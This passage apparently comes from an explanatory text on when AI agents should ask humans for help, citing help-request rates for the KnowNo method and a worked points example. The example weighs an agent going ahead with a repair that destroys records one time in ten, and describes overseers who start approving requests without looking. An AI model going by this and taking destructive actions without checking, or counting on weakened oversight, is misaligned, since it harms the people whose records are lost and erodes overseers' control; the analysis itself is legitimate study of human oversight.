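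Asking for help too often is also a burden on people. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that kept adding options until their total probability reached the target. In a toy-food sorting task, the simpler method asked for help at 87% of steps. KnowNo asked at 58% of steps, but still needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

Suppose asking a person lowers the score by 10 points, and a failed repair would lose only 20. If the repair works 90% of the time, asking prevents a loss of 2 points on average, which leaves a net loss of 8. Frequent questions may also make the answers worse. A person who gets dozens of requests a day, nearly all for repairs that would have worked, may start approving them without looking. If that happens, asking about A is worth 30 points on average, 10 less than going ahead without asking, and the agent still destroys the records one time in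 ten.
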